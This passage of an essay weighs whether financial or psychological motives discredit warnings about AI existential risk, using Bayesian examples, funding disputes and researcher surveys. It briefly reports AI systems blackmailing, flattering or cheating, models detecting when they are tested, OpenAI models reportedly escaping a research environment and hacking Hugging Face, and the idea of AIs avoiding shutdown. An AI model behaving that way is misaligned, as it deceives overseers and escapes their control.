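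It is often unclear whether a belief's origin should make us trust it less. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) discusses what he calls gray cases, where learning what influenced a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving it up. He argues that learning this can still give the believer a practical reason to look into the matter further.

### What a warning is worth

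Cohen and the volunteer were examining their own beliefs, but most people who hear about AI doom are judging someone else's. Ballantyne (2015) begins *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* by observing that most of what we believe comes from what others tell us. Simple arithmetic shows how a speaker's motive affects the value of their word.

Suppose a listener starts with a credence of 10 percent that some danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. An impartial adviser would warn her with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't. A warning is therefore four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying her odds by 4 gives 4 to 9, so the warning raises her credence to 31 percent.

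Now suppose the adviser profits from alarm, or needs it for some private reason, and would warn with probability 0.95 if the danger is real and 0.9 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is barely above 1, so her credence rises only from 10 to 10.5 percent.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it isn't | Credence after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
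| Impartial adviser | 0.8 | 0.2 | 31% |
| Motivated adviser | 0.95 | 0.9 | 10.5% |
| Either kind, equally likely | 0.875 | 0.55 | 15% |
| Adviser who loses by warning | 0.4 | 0.05 | 47% |

If she can't tell which kind of adviser she has, and thinks the two equally likely, she ends up at 15 percent. This is well short of halfway between 10.5 and 31 because motivated advisers warn more often than the other kind, so after hearing a warning she should think it about 78 percent likely that her adviser is motivated.

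The motive cancels the support that the warning would have given, leaving the listener at roughly her original 10 percent, not below it. For the warning to be evidence of safety, the adviser would have to be more likely to give it when there is no danger than when there is, and neither greed nor dread normally has that effect. A critic therefore can't infer "there is nothing to worry about" from "they are paid to say this." But if the listener's original 10 percent came from earlier warnings by the same people, she should discount those too.

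A motive to stay silent can also make a warning more valuable. The adviser in the last row of the table would lose money or standing by speaking up, and so rarely does it without cause.

The probabilities are invented, and 0.9 is a harsh assumption because it fits someone who would say nearly the same thing whatever the facts were. Ziva Kunda's motivated reasoners would be somewhat more sensitive to the evidence, since they reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a respectable case for it.

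### Checking the argument instead

So far the listener has had only the adviser's word. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a man called Arthur who hears a surprising claim about rocks from a famous geologist and gives it a 90 percent chance of being true. When a fourteen-year-old delinquent with occasional psychotic episodes makes an equally surprising claim, Arthur gives it 10 percent. This is sensible as long as both merely assert their claims. But if both give equally good, full technical arguments and their references check out, Arthur should hardly care which of them is the geologist.

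An expert's opinion is connected to the truth through the evidence that led the expert to it, so once Arthur has that evidence himself, he learns little more from the opinion. If *T* is the claim, *A* the argument and *E* the fact that an expert endorses it, then P(*T* | *A*, *E*) is about equal to P(*T* | *A*). Learning the argument screens off the authority of the person who made it, and it should screen off a bad motive in the same way. Someone who has added up Lewis's bank balance therefore doesn't need to examine his motives to judge whether he is right about it.

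Suppose the listener with the motivated adviser asks for the argument and examines it herself. The argument has a 0.8 probability of surviving her examination if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't. If it survives, her probability that the danger is real rises from 10 to 31 percent, as it would have on an impartial adviser's word. If the argument fails, her probability drops to about 3 percent. Checking the argument can therefore give her evidence that the danger isn't real, which learning about the adviser's motive could not.

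This only works to the extent that she can check the argument. Yudkowsky himself allows that judging a step in an argument may take an intuition built up over decades, and that a better authority is more likely to know about evidence on the other side. A listener who can follow nine steps of an argument for AI doom but not the tenth still has to trust the speaker on the tenth. Cegłowski compared AI risk to string theory because no experiment could test it. That was a reasonable complaint in 2016. Researchers can now run experiments on the behavior of capable AI systems, so outsiders can check more of the case, though nobody can yet test a superintelligence.

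A listener may also be bad at checking arguments and not know it. Cegłowski drew on Scott Alexander's essay about "epistemic learned helplessness". Alexander described reading crackpot histories as a young man. Each one convinced him completely until he read the rebuttal, which convinced him too. Because the histories contradicted one another, he decided that he could not trust his own sense of being convinced. In the terms of the example, if an argument would survive his examination with probability 0.8 whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is 1, and finding the argument persuasive should not change his belief. This reasoning is the best defense of the householder who sends the robed visitors away. It also applies to arguments that AI is safe, and it is a poor rule for a specialist who has learned to tell good arguments in the field from bad ones.

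### Who went looking for the arguments

Even someone who checks every step correctly can go wrong if another person chose what to show her. Suppose the motivated adviser has five independent arguments, each with the same chances of surviving her examination as before, and shows her only one that he knows will survive. If the danger is real, he is almost certain to have at least one such argument. If it isn't, the probability that he has one is still 0.67. Her credence should then rise from 10 percent to about 14 rather than 31, even though the argument she sees is as good as it was before. If she had seen all five and four had failed, her credence should have fallen below 1 percent. The adviser hasn't told her anything false, but she also needs to know how many arguments he went through and what happened to the rest.

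Sempere thinks something like this has happened with AI risk without anyone intending it. A small and intelligent community has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, and no comparable community has done the same for the opposing view. He quotes a fellow forecaster who compared this to Christian apologetics. People who find the case for Christianity absurd rarely devote their careers to refuting it, so even a fair-minded reader finds more and better-prepared arguments on the apologists' side. Similarly, an engineer who hears about AI doom and puts its probability at one in a million goes back to work instead of writing a rebuttal. The forecaster added that believers can have this advantage and still be right, as defenders of evolution were against creationists.

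Sempere's selection argument is better than the charge of motivated reasoning, because it requires no guesses about anyone's psychology and would work even if every believer were perfectly honest. Sempere (2025) has also made the charge of motivated reasoning, writing on Bluesky that some people badly want particular AI threats to be real and "bend evidence to fit their notions".

An employee of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that a large stock of arguments for AI risk is also what we would expect if the risk were real and people had noticed. He thought the pressures on the other side were at least as strong, since machine learning researchers far outnumber people who work on AI risk and have every reason to argue that their field is safe. He also thought that after decades of debate there were few important arguments left to find, and that uneven effort matters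 much less when people are looking for the thousandth argument than when they are looking for the tenth. He said that because of selection, a reader today mostly just has to search for a few more minutes.

His first point is correct, so nobody can discount the case for AI risk merely by counting the people who make it. His last point is weaker. He conceded that much of the effort to argue against AI risk has been shallow, the kind people put into winning an argument at the water cooler. If nobody has worked out a counterargument, a few more minutes of searching won't find it. Counterarguments have been missing in this way at least once. In the early 2000s, writers on AI risk often expected a fast takeoff, with AI going from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that great confidence in this was unreasonable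 at the time, because its supporters had not yet dealt with many possible arguments for a slower takeoff. When other people later published such arguments, a number of readers moved toward the slower view, though Garfinkel doesn't claim there is now a consensus against a fast takeoff.

The right discount for selection therefore depends on how hard capable people have looked for the other side's arguments, which varies across parts of the case. Sempere discounted heavily but still put the chance of doom by 2070 at about 10 percent. He thought estimates of 70 or 80 percent for a catastrophe within our lifetimes were probably just wrong.

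## What is known about why people believe or dismiss the risk?

The financial charge is easier to check than a theory about infancy or the need for religion, because salaries, shares and grants leave records. Marc Andreessen gave its best-known version in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023 on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z. He borrowed economists' distinction between the Baptists who wanted to ban alcohol for the public's good and the bootleggers who grew rich from Prohibition. SiliconANGLE (2023) summarized his argument about AI as Baptists spreading the panic and bootleggers taking advantage of it.

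Some of Andreessen's bootleggers are companies that want regulation to protect them from competitors. He pointed to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers wanted in order to rein in the biggest American banks, and said those banks are now much larger. He also counted as a bootlegger anyone who draws a salary or a grant for raising the alarm, and wrote that AI safety researchers "are paid to be doomers." He suspected that engineers who build AI while warning about it are boasting, since a person who confesses to endangering the world also claims to have done something important.

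Andreessen admitted that questioning people's motives is not enough, and he also argued that AI is math and code with no goals of its own. He wrote that the bootleggers, who stand to profit from regulation, exploit the Baptists, who sincerely believe in the danger, "even when the Baptists are right."

### Does fear help Anthropic write the rules?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, applied the bootlegger theory to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He said it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Sacks was responding to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory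 capture"*).

Sacks, who had by then left his White House job, repeated the accusation in August 2026. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) describes the alleged plan, in which Anthropic frightens the government into passing rules so strict that only Anthropic can easily comply with them. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied that the company tries to do the opposite by proposing rules that slow the leading developers and favor smaller ones. He said many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with revenue or training budgets below a set level, or apply only to the most advanced models.

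If Amodei describes the bills accurately, which anyone can check by reading them, they would be a poor way to destroy startups. They could still protect Anthropic from a successful startup, which would lose its exemption at about the point where it became a serious rival. But even a law that entrenched Anthropic would be weak evidence about whether Amodei believes his own warnings, because someone who sincerely thinks AI is dangerous and trusts his own company more than the others might write the same law.

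### Does doom sell AI?

Another financial theory treats the warnings as advertising. On this view, a machine that might kill everyone must be very powerful, so customers should want to use it and investors should want to own part of it. The complaint that set off the August quarrel counts somewhat against this theory. The investor Gavin Baker had said on a podcast that Amodei was turning the public against AI, which fed opposition to data centers and made business harder for the whole industry. The same warnings could impress investors and alarm voters, and investors don't seem to have minded them, since Kahn gives Anthropic's valuation in May 2026 as $965 billion. But defenders of the theory still need to explain why a company would think the advertising is worth the public hostility.

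The theory also does not easily explain why some people give up money to warn about the risk. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, writing that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade." Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon had been there for four months and that employees don't own any of their stock until they have stayed for six. He told her he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Mills added that other researchers have resigned over safety, but presumably after their stock had vested.

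Coxon resembles the adviser in the earlier table who loses by warning, though he didn't give up everything. He still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, and his post had drawn more than 115 million views, and attention is also a reward. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but was worried about what competition would make it do later. His sacrifice is good evidence that he means what he says, but judging whether he is right requires other evidence, such as his report that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them.

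In an earlier case, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although OpenAI had made signing a condition of keeping his equity. He put the equity at about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the condition after the press reported it, which let him keep the equity, but he had refused before he knew it would do so.

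Some people who still work at Anthropic say similar things. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic has no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. CBS News then published *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). This would be an unusual form of marketing, since few firms attract customers by saying that they don't know how to make their product safe.

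Outside campaigners have also acted in ways that a simple marketing explanation of the warnings doesn't predict. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." This doesn't show why Anthropic's own executives issue warnings, and they may have commercial reasons that the campaigners lack.

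*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, is harder to interpret. In it, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Such people could lose a good deal in a real slowdown, but they asked for the ability to slow down later, and signing did not require anyone to stop work. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks an agreement could be harder to reach than the Cold War nuclear arms treaties. People give up very little by making a request that is unlikely to succeed, so a signature is weaker evidence of conviction than Coxon's resignation.

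### What the doomers earn

Andreessen's remark about people "paid to be doomers" fits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) better than it fits Coxon. Critics put Yudkowsky's pay there at $600,000 a year and Soares's at $235,000, and they argue that donations would stop if the two men announced that AI was safe. These are large salaries for a nonprofit. Defenders compare them with pay at OpenAI, where they say a catastrophic-risk researcher starts at $310,000 to $460,000 before equity. Soares worked as an engineer at Microsoft and Google and could probably earn more by going back. People disagree about whether Yudkowsky could also earn more elsewhere, and his critics say he has no practical skill with modern AI systems.

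The timing of Yudkowsky's pay matters more than the amount. He says that he first worried about controlling AI in 2001, when his institute's main backer was funding an attempt to build it as quickly as possible, and that he told the backer so. He was not well paid for years afterwards, so his salary can't have produced the belief. Likewise, the tycoons' interest can't have produced the idea, because, as Scott Alexander pointed out, it reached Silicon Valley from elsewhere.

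Self-interest could still help to preserve a belief it didn't produce, because someone who reaches a conclusion honestly and then builds a career on it has a reason not to look too hard for mistakes. Yudkowsky seems to have recognized the problem, since he says a donor once gave him cryptocurrency partly so that he could afford to change his mind. The gift would protect him from poverty if he did, but it would do less to protect his standing among people who admire him for having seen the danger first.

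The views of younger researchers in the field are hard to interpret for a different reason. Much of the philanthropic money for AI safety has come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A funder that takes the danger seriously will tend to hire and support people who already do. Their pay and opinions would then be correlated even if the money had never changed anyone's mind. But the funding would still affect who has time to write, which adds to the imbalance in arguments that Nuño Sempere described.

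### Who gains if the danger is small

Andreessen wrote that the statements of paid doomers "should be processed appropriately." The same rule applies to his own essay, since he runs a firm that invests in technology companies and was arguing against restrictions on AI. Sacks and Baker are also investors. Far more money is at stake in AI development than MIRI could ever pay.

Three founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate software engineering and eventually all valuable work, are a more instructive example because they argue in detail. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize Yudkowsky and Soares for supporting their book with parables instead of experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AI systems alien motives, and they cite chatbots that blackmail, flatter or cheat. The founders reply that people do all these things,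 so the examples fit human motives better than alien ones. They also argue that developers have made language models steadily more controllable by releasing them, finding faults and fixing them, and they see no reason for this to suddenly stop working.

One reader of the essay called the arguments reasonable but found it hard to read them in good faith, given the authors' business. Another replied by pointing to the salaries at MIRI. Barnett defended himself by saying that he had been publicly skeptical of the case for doom since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start an AI company. This defense works as well for him as it does for Yudkowsky, with the same caveat. Barnett thinks the financial charge against Yudkowsky is very weak, and that people's social circles influence them far more than money does.

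The founders' argument about control can be tested against events, but not by examining their finances. Kahn reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That counts against being too confident that developers can control their systems. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and added new safeguards, which is roughly the process of finding and fixing faults that Barnett and his co-authors rely on. Both sides can cite the incident without mentioning anyone's financial interests.

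Money is only one possible reason to dismiss the danger. A person who has spent twenty years on machine learning may not want to hear that the field could end in disaster, especially from someone who has never trained a model. Fear can also lead people to ignore a threat, just as Valentine thinks it leads them to exaggerate one. These explanations are as plausible as the theories about doomers, and as easy to invent. A skeptic who says that AI has no goals may be protecting a career, but may also have held that view as a student, before the career began.

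### What surveys of researchers show

The main surveys of AI researchers measured what people think and, in one case, what they know, so they provide only indirect evidence about motive. Two methods that these surveys did not use could test more directly whether a motive produces a belief. A researcher could record people's opinions before they join an AI company or a safety group and ask again a few years later. A researcher could also run an experiment that gives some participants a financial stake in one answer and see whether they judge the same evidence differently.

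In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In one version, 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent, far below Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers. Most people who publish at these venues don't work on AI safety, so the idea that doomers are paid to worry can't explain results like these.

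The survey's questions may have raised its numbers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, was one of roughly 20,000 people invited to take the survey, but he declined after reading it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from the doomers' point of view. If other skeptics reacted as he did, the respondents were more worried than the field as a whole.

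Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the replies by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4 percent of 3,718 replies named existential risk, compared with 10.6 percent for malicious use and 8.8 percent for misinformation. Another 4 percent named the problem of aligning or controlling AI. These results are compatible with those of Grace and colleagues, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about something more likely.

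The share of people who named existential risk was about the same in universities as in companies. If a corporate salary made people play down the danger, or play it up as advertising, the two groups should differ. Pressures in both directions could cancel out, so the similarity is only modest evidence against a strong effect of money.

Who chooses to take part makes a much bigger difference. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event answered a slightly altered version of the extinction question. Their average answer before the event was 50.5 percent. People who choose to spend an evening on the subject are unusual, and we can't tell from their answers whether they came because they were worried or for some reason that also made them worry.

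Opinion about policy may have moved further than these figures suggest. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. People can want a slowdown because they worry about jobs or misuse, so the survey doesn't show how many believe in doom. But it does make alarm harder to attribute to one odd subculture.

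### Ignorance, worldview or motive?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to explain the disagreement by asking 111 AI experts how well they knew the ideas under debate. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. Sixty-three percent of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name. Experts who knew it better were less inclined to say that people overstate catastrophic risks.

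Field concludes that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. The correlation is weak, at -0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, because someone who finds the subject silly is less likely to read about it than someone who finds it frightening. Someone who attributes skepticism to motivated reasoning could add that skeptics avoid the literature because it threatens them. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

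Opinion correlated much more closely with occupation. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Self-interest could explain why safety researchers and people in industry differed, but academics, who have less to gain from AI sales, answered much like people in industry. The gap of 0.3 between those two groups means little because only about 18 respondents worked in industry. Most of the roughly ten safety researchers were recruited through the fellowship program that funded the survey, and people who think the danger is exaggerated seldom choose that career. Only about a tenth of the experts Field emailed replied.

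Field also ran an experiment in which each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed whichever passage people read. Field suggests that participants may have been defending a worldview. That is possible, but an expert could also reasonably keep the same opinion after five minutes' reading. Only 87 people remained at that stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

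For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 participants discuss their differences over several weeks. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The skeptical group, mostly forecasters with strong records on world events, put it at 0.12 percent. Neither side moved much toward the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might narrow the gap, but the answer to one of the best was expected to close only about a twentieth of it.

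Motivated reasoning would produce this kind of stubbornness, but so would honest differences in assumptions about how fast the world changes and who has the burden of proof. One result favors the second explanation. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm and the concerned group gave 40 percent. That question also covered population collapse and widespread misery, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with those from the other question. But if one group were generally drawn to the idea of catastrophe, or the other generally refused to think about it, the groups should have been far apart on both questions.
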